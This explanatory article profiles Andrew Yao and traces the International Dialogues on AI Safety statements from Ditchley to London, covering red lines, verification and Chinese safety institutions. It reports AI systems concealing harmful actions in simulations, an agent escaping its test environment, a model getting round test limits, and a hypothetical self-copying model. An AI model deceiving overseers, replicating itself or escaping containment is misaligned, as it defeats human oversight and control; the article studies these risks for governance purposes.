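# Andrew Yao and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

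## Who Andrew Yao is and how the Dialogues began

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智) is a Chinese computer scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. In 2023 he helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where scientists from China and the West agree on public statements about the extreme risks of artificial intelligence. The group has met five times: at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in 2026.

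### Yao's work and posts

Yao earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1972 and another in computer science at the University of Illinois in 1975. He then taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and, from 1986, Princeton. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him the 2000 Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation, particularly pseudorandom numbers, cryptography and communication complexity.

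A pseudorandom number generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that looks random. Before Yao, the quality of a generator was a matter of opinion, according to the award announcement on Tsinghua University's site, *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins* (2001). Yao defined a good generator as one whose output no polynomial-time test can tell from truly random bits. (Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) He also proved that it is enough to consider one kind of test. If no efficient program that has seen the first bits of the string can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss, the string will pass every other efficient test too. Yao also started the field of communication complexity, which measures how much two or more parties must tell each other to work out an answer that depends on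 what each of them holds. In cryptography, he asked in 1982 how two parties can compute a joint result without showing each other their data, as when two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have.

Much of this work is mathematics about parties who do not trust each other, which makes it relevant to AI diplomacy. At Venice, the IDAIS signatories asked for ways to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets. Yao has also complained that AI systems lack the theoretical guarantees that researchers in his own field expect.

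In 2004 Yao left Princeton for a full-time chair at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A year later he opened a computer science programme there, nicknamed the "Yao Class", according to Macau University of Science and Technology's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, Doctor of Science honoris causa*. Fortune (2024) called him the mentor of some of China's most successful tech entrepreneurs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences made him a foreign member in 2004 and a full member in 2016. His CV, Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, lists him as dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences since 2011 and of the College of AI since April 2024. He is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which was a partner in the 2025 IDAIS meeting. Yao warns about AI while also doing research in the field, and several recent papers on his CV are about making large language models reason better.

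### Track II and the example of Pugwash

IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between private experts from different countries who have no authority to bind their governments. The participants may know officials well, but they speak for themselves. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a manual for people who organise such meetings on AI. Fynn Heide was an organiser of IDAIS, and the manual came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as a press release with the first IDAIS statement. It is fair to read the manual as an unusually frank statement of the organisers' own theory of what they were doing.

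The Dialogues are modelled on the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet over the danger of nuclear weapons, and the first group met in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The conferences continued through the Cold War and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits them with influencing the partial ban on nuclear tests, the treaties that limited the spread of nuclear weapons and the building of missile defences, and the conventions against chemical and biological weapons. His account is generous, and he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. Guest and colleagues mention only the test ban and the missile treaty, and they also describe many problems. Pugwash took much of its money from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought biased towards communism,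 and this damaged its credibility in the United States. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. Visa trouble kept some scientists away, and the Chinese took little part.

Guest and colleagues expect much of the influence of a meeting of this kind to come from participants who talk privately to their own institutions. A public statement has the narrower effect of showing people in each country that experts in the other are worried too. That matters if American and Chinese developers would otherwise both skip a safety measure because each assumes the other will. A statement can also give officials something to adopt. Guest and colleagues cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists proposed safety rules for work on recombinant DNA and the US National Institutes of Health took up their recommendations.

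Participants often cannot control what their own employers do, let alone a state. The manual says everyone in the room should understand this, so that nobody feels betrayed when a company or university does the opposite of what its professor said. It also says Chinese participants will probably have closer ties to government on average than Americans do, which may limit what they can say and will affect how others interpret it. The manual lists several ways a dialogue could do harm. Discussing how powerful AI may become can make people more eager to build it. Scientists who attend may be seen at home as consorting with an adversary. Technical know-how could leak, though the manual describes this risk as small because researchers who want to share a result can publish it.

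The comparison with Pugwash has a weakness that the manual does not discuss at length. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and could disarm if scientists persuaded them, but private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so a government that accepts a recommendation still has to impose it on those companies.

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Four people convened the first meeting: Yao; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, also a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Yao and Zhang were both at Tsinghua, in Beijing.

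FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, did the practical work. Its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) describes it as organiser and facilitator, in partnership with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped to develop the event, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum began as a project under FAR.AI, which provided its legal and financial structure. FAR.AI dates the separation to the second half of 2024 in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* and announced it in May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, a sensible precaution after what Eaton's money did to Pugwash. The organisers have been less strict about location.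 The manual recommends neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, but IDAIS has met in England, China and Italy.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park in October 2023, though accounts often get the place or date wrong. Gardels places it at Bletchley Park, which was the site of the British government's AI Safety Summit that opened on 1 November. The IDAIS site prints 31 October beside the event, but that must be the publication date, because the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release of that day, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), puts the meeting "earlier this month".

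Four of the release's nineteen signatories were at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Guest and colleagues use the Beijing academy as their example of how close Chinese AI is to the state. They describe it as a quasi-government organisation, with funding from the central government and the city of Beijing, and as one of the leading developers of frontier models, the most capable of their day. No signatory gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and most would not have to meet the demands that the release made of developers.

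More is known about how the group arrived at a text in its later meetings. According to the organisers' overview on the site of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the scientists in Beijing spent the first day on technical and policy discussions, which ended in a consensus statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. In Venice, the participants also agreed on a statement first, then presented it to a group of policymakers and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reports that the participants in London in 2026 drafted and signed their text within three days. These accounts don't cover who writes the first draft or what happens when one participant cannot accept a sentence.

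A consensus text is good evidence of what each signatory will accept but weaker evidence of what any one of them would ask for alone, which limits what it can show about Yao's own views. Yao and Russell signed the same Ditchley statement, but their comments in the release differed. Russell said of developers who cannot show that their systems are safe that "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao said that we should "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI".

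### What the Ditchley signatories asked for

The statement opens with a call for governments to cooperate and to rein in reckless competition. The signatories then warn of misuse, saying that people can easily get round the safety filters on current systems and that frontier systems may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also warn of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Even AI that does what its designers intend, they add, could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". They conclude that "in the coming decades" AI may pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Chinese version is slightly firmer, using 将 ("will") where the English has "may pose". Neither version uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches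 people across most intellectual tasks. AGI, for which there is no agreed test, became the focus of the meetings in Beijing and Venice.

The first demand on governments at home is compulsory **registration** of the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. The purpose is modest, to let governments see what exists. Nobody can measure a model's capability before it is trained, so a duty to register its creation needs a stand-in for capability, and computing power is the obvious candidate. Guest and colleagues point out that advanced training runs need large clusters of specialised chips, which a government can track, and the Ditchley signatories ask governments to monitor large data centres. Registering every user of an open model would be harder, since anyone can download one and alter it at home.

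Besides registration, the signatories want governments to track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers' model safety and information security. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems will behave. This is the least unusual part of the statement, and it already had broad support in the West. In a survey of 51 experts that Guest and colleagues cite, 98 per cent agreed at least somewhat that leading labs should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models. The survey seems to have reached only Western experts, and the manual raises the question of whether Chinese experts would agree. At Ditchley, four Chinese experts did agree, and they wanted governments to make the audits compulsory.

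**Shutdown** is the most drastic demand. The signatories want governments to define red lines, things that an AI system must never do whatever the benefit. If a system crosses one, its operators must terminate it at once, "including all copies". This is at least conceivable for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are free to download. The London signatories of 2026 acknowledge this when they call such releases irreversible. The group did not define any red lines at Ditchley, but took up that task in Beijing five months later.

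The same paragraph makes a more durable demand, that developers of the most advanced models should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and again before release, that their systems will not cross the red lines. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the law on medicines and aircraft already does. The Chinese version is again stronger, since developers *must* prove this *in order to obtain the regulator's approval*, which amounts to a licence. But the signatories do not say what would count as proof, and they admit that adequate safety will need "immense research progress". A regulator applying the clause in 2023 would have had to refuse the most advanced systems or accept something well short of proof.

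International coordination takes up less of the text than press coverage suggests. The signatories want an "international coordination process" for advanced AI and a global network of institutions for safety research and governance. They do not propose an international regulator or give any new body power over anyone. The proposal for an international body to set standards came at Venice.

The signatories ask leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development budget to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. This is the only number in the statement. A fixed share grows with the industry, but the signatories don't define "safety". Guest and colleagues observe that insights about safety and capability are closely intertwined. For instance, work that makes a model follow instructions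 more reliably also makes it a better product. A company could therefore get much of the way to the target by relabelling its existing work. Auditors would need an agreed definition of safety before anyone could be held to the target.

### The statement in the Financial Times

On the eve of the Bletchley summit, the Financial Times reported that several Chinese academics, including Yao, had signed a statement on the existential risk from AI. Extracts appear in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body*. According to the newspaper, the group wanted an international regulatory body, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and instant "shutdown" procedures. It also wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety.

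This is almost certainly the Ditchley statement. The newspaper quotes the phrase "existential risk to humanity", which appears in the English text, and both refer to the coming decades. Yao and Bengio signed both, the dates fit, and the points about registration, audits and shutdown match. The journalist seems to have simplified two details, changing one third to 30 per cent and the "coordination process" to a "regulatory body". The rounding is harmless, but the second change makes it appear that Yao and three colleagues at Chinese institutions called for international regulation of AI. At that point, they had endorsed only coordination between governments that would each regulate at home.

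## The 2024 statements: red lines in Beijing, enforcement in Venice

The Ditchley signatories had asked governments to define red lines but suggested none. On 10 and 11 March 2024 a larger group met in Beijing, with the Beijing Academy of AI as co-host, and listed five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They said they would add to the list at later meetings.

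### The five red lines

1. Copying and self-improvement: an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories count exact copies and also "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".
2. Power seeking: a system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. Weapons: a system must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
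4. Cyberattacks: a system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. Deception: a system must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception are about what a system *can* do, so a model could cross them in a laboratory without having harmed anyone. That makes them suitable for testing before release. But ability depends on surroundings, and the signatories do not say whether a model is "able" to copy itself if it knows how but has no access to its own weights. The line on power seeking is about conduct, so nobody could show a breach until the system had acted.

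The ban on deception covers a model that regularly hides its hacking skill from its testers, but not a chatbot that lies to a customer. The other red lines depend on this one, because a model that can fool its testers can also pass the tests for the others.

### How the signatories meant to enforce them

At Ditchley the group had tied registration to a model's capability alone. In Beijing it asked for registration of training runs as well as models, above thresholds of computing power or capability. It also asked that governments have "levers" to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models.

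The closest thing to a sanction is a condition on trade. Each country would adopt requirements in line with a global standard, an international audit would check its regulations, and its access to global markets would depend on the result. This could work well on a small country that exports AI services. It would put less pressure on the United States or China, which have large domestic markets, and would not restrain military systems that are not for sale.

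As at Ditchley, the signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They added that developers might meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In 2024, developers of large language models could offer only tests, which can reveal an ability more easily than they can rule one out. The signatories therefore wanted researchers to turn the red lines into working tests before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also repeated the Ditchley demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety.

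### Who signed, and the meeting with officials

IDAIS lists twenty-four signatories to the Beijing statement, about half of whom worked at Chinese institutions. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

The Beijing signatories also included several people from Chinese business: Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of the model developer Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and Edward Tian, chairman of AsiaInfo. No leading developer outside China had a senior employee on the list, and nobody signed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

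Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, was among the executives at the second day's meeting with Chinese officials. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The Financial Times, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took their presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". That may be right, but the organisers name none of the officials and report no promise from them. The evidence of agreement among the scientists is better. Silicon UK reported that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who took part and signed the statement, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines.

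### Testing the line on self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better one, which helps build a better one still. By late 2026 leading companies were openly pursuing it. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian describes the 2028 target of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as fully automated AI that builds the next generation of itself.

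OpenAI has already automated part of the work. According to 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026), the company disclosed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, given only vague instructions, ran the whole post-training of a smaller model called Luna. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a mass of text. Sol's work on Luna probably does not cross the Beijing line, because people asked for it and Luna is presumably less able than Sol. An automated researcher working on OpenAI's next flagship model would be creating a system of "similar or greater abilities", so whether it crossed the line would depend on whether people had approved and assisted the work.

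Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, is the more awkward case because Zhang Peng signed the red line. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports that the company raised the money in September 2026, partly for "a fully self-training system". Zhipu defined the term in its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, which 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* describes in detail. The next model in its GLM series is to train in environments that the previous one built, forming a loop of recursive self-improvement.

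The loop has three parts:

- Models generate training data and check one another's work, while people make spot checks.
- AI agents turn real tasks into training exercises and confirm that the exercises can be solved.
- Models help to improve the software on which they train and run.

About 60 per cent of the net proceeds, some HK$23.5 billion, will go to this system, the next base models and computing infrastructure together.

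Some of this already happens. According to SiliconANGLE, Zhipu's agents built the practice environments for GLM-5.3, and a separate "judge agent" checked the exercises. In September Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, announced that an agent running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of deploying a related model on Chinese chips. 吕 (2026) reports in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* that the job took two weeks and raised throughput 3.2 times. Tang said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reports from the same announcement that people still set the goals, build the feedback environments and review every high-risk change.

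On that description, Zhipu had not crossed the line in September 2026, because people both approved the work and helped with it, and faster software does not in itself make a model more capable. But if people must review only the high-risk changes, whoever classifies the changes also controls how much human approval remains.

At a results briefing in August, Zhipu's managers described a more ambitious goal, a next flagship model that would train itself from start to finish. They thought the hardest problem was whether the model could judge when to stop training and correct its own errors. 字母榜 thinks the industry is a long way from this and expects people to intervene often for some time.

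If Zhipu succeeds, its executives will have approved the project, and its staff will have supplied the chips and electricity. On a loose reading, that counts as approval and assistance, so the project stays within the red line, as would almost any other project a company starts on purpose. On a strict reading, people must approve each significant step and contribute work that the system cannot do without. Zhipu would then cross the line as soon as its plan worked, because full self-training is meant to make human help unnecessary. The strict reading fits the text better, because the signatories required both approval and assistance and ruled out even the ability to do without them.

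The wording seems meant for a runaway system, and it works for that case. It works badly for a company that deliberately automates its own research, because it doesn't specify how often people must approve, who they are or how much they must understand. A clearer rule would require a named person to approve each training run after seeing the test results, and would require people to carry out at least one necessary step.

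In *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Li (2026) reports that Tang calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that also creates new risks for human oversight.

### Venice: safety as a global public good

The third meeting took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the meeting's purpose as finding ways to enforce the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that developers must show that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Tang Jie signed this time, as Zhipu's chief scientist, and so endorsed the idea behind the line that his company may one day cross. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, also signed.

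Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be shut out. Such goods tend to be underfunded because everyone hopes someone else will pay. The signatories argue more simply that because the risks are global, states should treat safety as a global public good and govern the risks together. They want states to keep AI safety outside their competition over capabilities, as an area of academic and technical cooperation.

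Safety research fits the economists' definition well, since a published method for detecting deception protects everyone who uses it. Restraint fits less well, because if one careless developer can cause a global disaster, the world's safety depends on the least careful developer, however much the others spend. Shared research would not solve that problem, so the signatories also propose institutions and rules.

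**Emergency preparedness** would start with each state setting up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure by developers and "tripwires", presumably signs of danger that trigger a response agreed in advance. The authorities would report incidents to one another and draw up a global contingency plan. Later, the body could set standards and use access to markets to enforce them. This goes well beyond the Ditchley statement. In the longer term, the signatories want an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

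The **safety assurance framework** relies on early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing is enough for models below these thresholds, but the developer of a model above them must submit a safety case, defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States should require independent audits before release, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. They "could" also require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continues or the model is released. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks should shut a model down safely if someone uses it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

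**Independent research on safety and verification** is meant to let outsiders check all this. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into global funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. The first goal is to let a state confirm a developer's test results and check that the promised safeguards are in place, without learning the developer's secrets. Later, states might check one another's claims, including their declarations of large training runs. The signatories mention independent audits, software that keeps logs, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

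For example, suppose a developer registers the training run of a model, M, because it exceeds a threshold of computing power. Halfway through, testers find that M can complete most of the steps needed to copy itself to a rented server. This crosses an early-warning threshold for the first red line, so the developer stops training and prepares a safety case. Independent experts approve M for release on condition that it never has access to its own weights. Months later, monitors find that a customer has obtained the weights and that M is starting copies of itself on servers in three countries. Some copies still have their automatic checks, which stop them. The home authority alerts its counterparts, the tripwire activates the contingency plan, and each authority orders data centres in its country to shut down the remaining copies.

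The plan could fail at the last step. If one country thinks the alarm is false, or a rival's trick, it can leave the copies running. The international body could threaten its access to markets, but that would take much longer than M needs to make another copy.

### Objections to red lines

Under the Beijing statement, a system must not "unduly" gain power or "substantially" help with weapons, and regulators could reasonably disagree about both words. The line on cyberattacks is similarly vague. 可 (2026), in *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑*, reports that Zhipu and several Chinese security teams have found 2,436 flaws in real software since the release of GLM-5.2. Finding a flaw helps defenders but is also the first step of an attack, and the Beijing text does not specify how many further steps a model may be able to take alone.

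No court exists to make the red lines precise case by case, as courts do for words like "reasonable" in laws. The Venice thresholds address the vagueness better, because a regulator can attach a test and a score to each of them, and in 2025 the Shanghai signatories asked for red lines that outsiders could verify. Zeng Yi signed both 2024 statements, and in his paper with Guan and colleagues he calls for clear red lines that constrain "related AI actors" as well as AI systems. That would help with the Zhipu case, where people make the important decisions.

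Checking compliance is harder still. The Venice signatories concede that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model, but they argue that trusted verification methods have helped rival states reach agreements before and could do so again. A copy of a model fits on a few disks, however, so it is harder to find than the missiles that arms inspectors counted. Large training runs are easier to find because they use clusters of chips. Verification is therefore more promising for the training of powerful models than for their later use, but even verifying training depends on research that the signatories were still calling on others to fund.

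Private scientists also cannot bind states, and the organisers never claimed they could. Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the meetings, said at the time of the Venice meeting that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements in forming their policies, but he gave no example. Zhipu is a more worrying case, because its chief executive had far more control over his company than any professor has over a government. Two of its leaders signed, but the company still made self-training a main use of its new money.

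The last objection is about power. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a China Daily article that also appears on Tsinghua University's site, Dong (2025) observes that experts keep signing declarations about shared risks and that countries then go back to competing. Dong thinks this happens because defining the risk has itself become a form of competition. In Dong's view, Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, which makes their own companies both the danger and the indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics, where they have experience as regulators. China says that AI safety is a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. The Venice statement's central claim is also that AI safety is a global public good, so by Dong's account its signatories had adopted China's preferred language.

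The signatories could reply that their text combines the American concern with the Chinese phrase, and that people from both countries accepted it. That makes it harder to see the statement as a victory for either side, though it does not help countries that were not represented. Dong does not deny that the dangers are real, and wants solid technical research and contingency mechanisms, which are much of what the Venice group proposed. They disagree mainly about a single global framework, which Dong thinks is neither achievable nor necessary. Dong would rather let different systems of governance compete and learn from each other. This is sensible for harms that stay within one country, such as those from a biased hiring tool, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that can copy itself abroad, since other countries would suffer from one country's failure before they could learn from it.

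## The 2025 and 2026 statements, and what governments have done

### Shanghai, July 2025

Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Safe AI Forum co-hosted the Dialogues in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. One of the Beijing red lines had been a ban on systems that deceive their makers, and the Shanghai statement is about evidence that some systems have begun to do so. Its main claim, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, is that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at safety and control.

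A system has the capability if it can do this when someone sets it up to, and the propensity if it tends to do it unasked. Propensity is more serious, and it is harder to prove because testers must show that they did not steer the system into the behaviour.

The evidence consists of experiments and case studies in which models misled people or worked around their controls. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) cites reports of such behaviour from the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers at Yao's institutes have found it too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a study by a team that included Xu Wei, a vice-dean under Yao at Tsinghua, who later signed the Shanghai statement. The team ran 14,400 simulations of high-stakes decisions with 12 leading models. Many of the models took harmful actions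 that nobody had asked for and then tried to cover them up, and models that reasoned better often behaved worse.

A simulation is weaker evidence than a real incident, since a model may behave differently when the stakes are real. But a real incident followed a year later, in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. The incident is better evidence of weak containment than of deception, but it makes it hard to call the Shanghai signatories alarmist.

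One of their three demands was **safety assurance**, which would require developers to evaluate their advanced models rigorously, have people attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. Monitoring after release matters most if the main claim is right, because a deceptive model may pass its tests.

**Global verifiable red lines** would cover a system's actions, whereas several of the Beijing red lines covered its abilities. An international body would coordinate the standards and verification. An outsider can search a system's records for a forbidden action, but only after it has happened.

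The third demand is for research on AI that is **safe by design**, rather than safeguards that developers add later. Nobody yet knows how to build a large language model this way. The Shanghai AI Laboratory announced a project toward this goal within days of the meeting, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), but the project aims to verify the code that AI agents write, which is much easier to check than the agents themselves.

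### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. The scientists focused on people who misuse AI, whereas in Shanghai they had worried about systems that escape control. They wrote that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs and raises the damage an attacker can do. They mentioned loss of control only near the end of their statement, among the later risks for which they said the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning.

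The change of subject makes diplomacy easier. The US and Chinese governments may disagree about whether AI could escape human control, but neither wants criminals to be able to shut down its power grid. The London text also proposes no red lines and no new international regulator. Governments could carry out most of its proposals at home without waiting for a treaty.

In the English text that Tsinghua University published, the signatories predict that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". By non-state actors they mean individuals, criminal groups and other private bodies that want to misuse AI. They add that some damage is now likely because preparation has lagged. In the Chinese version, they use stronger wording and describe the damage as now hard to avoid.

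The year ends in April 2027. Because the forecast is about access, it could come true without any attack, and the word "certain" leaves room for argument about which capabilities count. Several events since April bear on it:

- After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. This is in a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Anyone can download a model that is good enough for serious security work.
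- In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the limits of a British government test environment.
- In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

The forecast therefore looks sound about what AI can do. None of these cases involves an unskilled person using AI to do what only a state could do before, so the forecast's claim about who can do it remains open.

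The signatories give no date for the biological threat. They say that within two years frontier systems went from scoring well below experts with doctorates to beating them at open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. They also say that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with "some steps" of laboratory work, and that if the trend continues, many more people may "soon" be able to attempt attacks that would cause mass casualties. Answering questions well is a long way from completing an attack, though, and the signatories don't claim that AI could help non-experts with every step.

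The signatories' priorities for cybersecurity begin with hardening critical infrastructure. Leading AI countries should build their own capacity to test what models can do in an attack. Above agreed thresholds, governments and developers should require tests before release and delay it if necessary, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Vetted defenders should get early access to the most capable models so that they can repair flaws first, and other users should have to prove who they are. Hugging Face's trouble with the restricted American models is a good argument for giving defenders early access. The signatories also want countries to share signs of attack and governments to pay for replacing old software.

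For biology, the signatories want developers to combine several safeguards and to limit the most dangerous capabilities and data to vetted users. Supervision would come in tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen orders, which the signatories call an immediate priority. This may be the most practical proposal in any of the five statements, because it screens purchases of a physical product that attackers need whichever AI model they use.

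Members of the group disagree about open models. Singer and colleagues report that Fu Ying, the former vice-minister who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, has publicly argued against Bengio that open models are safer because more people can spot their problems. The London statement calls for developers to delay risky releases and remove dangerous biological knowledge from training data, but not for a ban on open models. It notes that filtering alone is not a lasting solution.

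### CnAISDA and Yao's part in it

The clearest institutional change in China is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It made its debut on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, which Tsinghua University reported the next day in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Some accounts wrongly date it to June 2025, probably because the first detailed study of it, by Singer and colleagues, appeared on 16 June.

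Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised the launch with a Tsinghua institute and is one of the association's founding members. Yao gave a speech there on the growth of Chinese safety research and the need for international cooperation. In July 2026, he opened a closed meeting that CnAISDA held in Shanghai and presented his Tsinghua team's work on automatic tests of frontier models. According to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), he told the meeting that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations.

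CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, and its main job is to represent China abroad. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had begun with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. An official of China's main planning agency confirmed in July 2025 that CnAISDA had government support. Singer and colleagues think this support comes mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions.

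There is a good case that the Dialogues helped to create CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues name four notable figures in its creation: Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All four had signed IDAIS statements before the launch. The document CnAISDA handed out in Paris doesn't mention the Dialogues, but some of its language is very close to theirs. In it, CnAISDA calls for "early warning thresholds", a central idea at Venice, and for agreement on red lines. In the Chinese text, it asks for the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models, almost exactly what the Beijing signatories had asked for eleven months earlier.

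That is evidence of influence on CnAISDA's founders, who were largely the same people, but weaker evidence of influence on the government. Singer and colleagues trace the association's international origins mainly to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes and Chinese experts began to want one too. Guest, one of the three, had earlier worked with Heide on the manual on AI dialogues, so he is unlikely to underrate the influence of such meetings.

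### China's safety frameworks

In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. Copying and power seeking had been the first two Beijing red lines. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Version 3.0, from September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. Thorbecke notes that this warning also came out in English.

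The overlap has other possible explanations. These ideas were common in writing on AI safety well before 2024. In 2021, China's science ministry had also published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that produced them and later joined the Dialogues, so some of the influence may have run from Chinese policy to the Dialogues.

The only direct sign of the dialogues' influence is a commentary on the 2024 framework by experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory. According to Concordia AI, they quoted the Venice statement in the commentary, which appeared in a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. This shows that experts close to the state read the statement and found it useful to cite, but not that the statement shaped the framework, since the two came out in the same month and the commentary came later.

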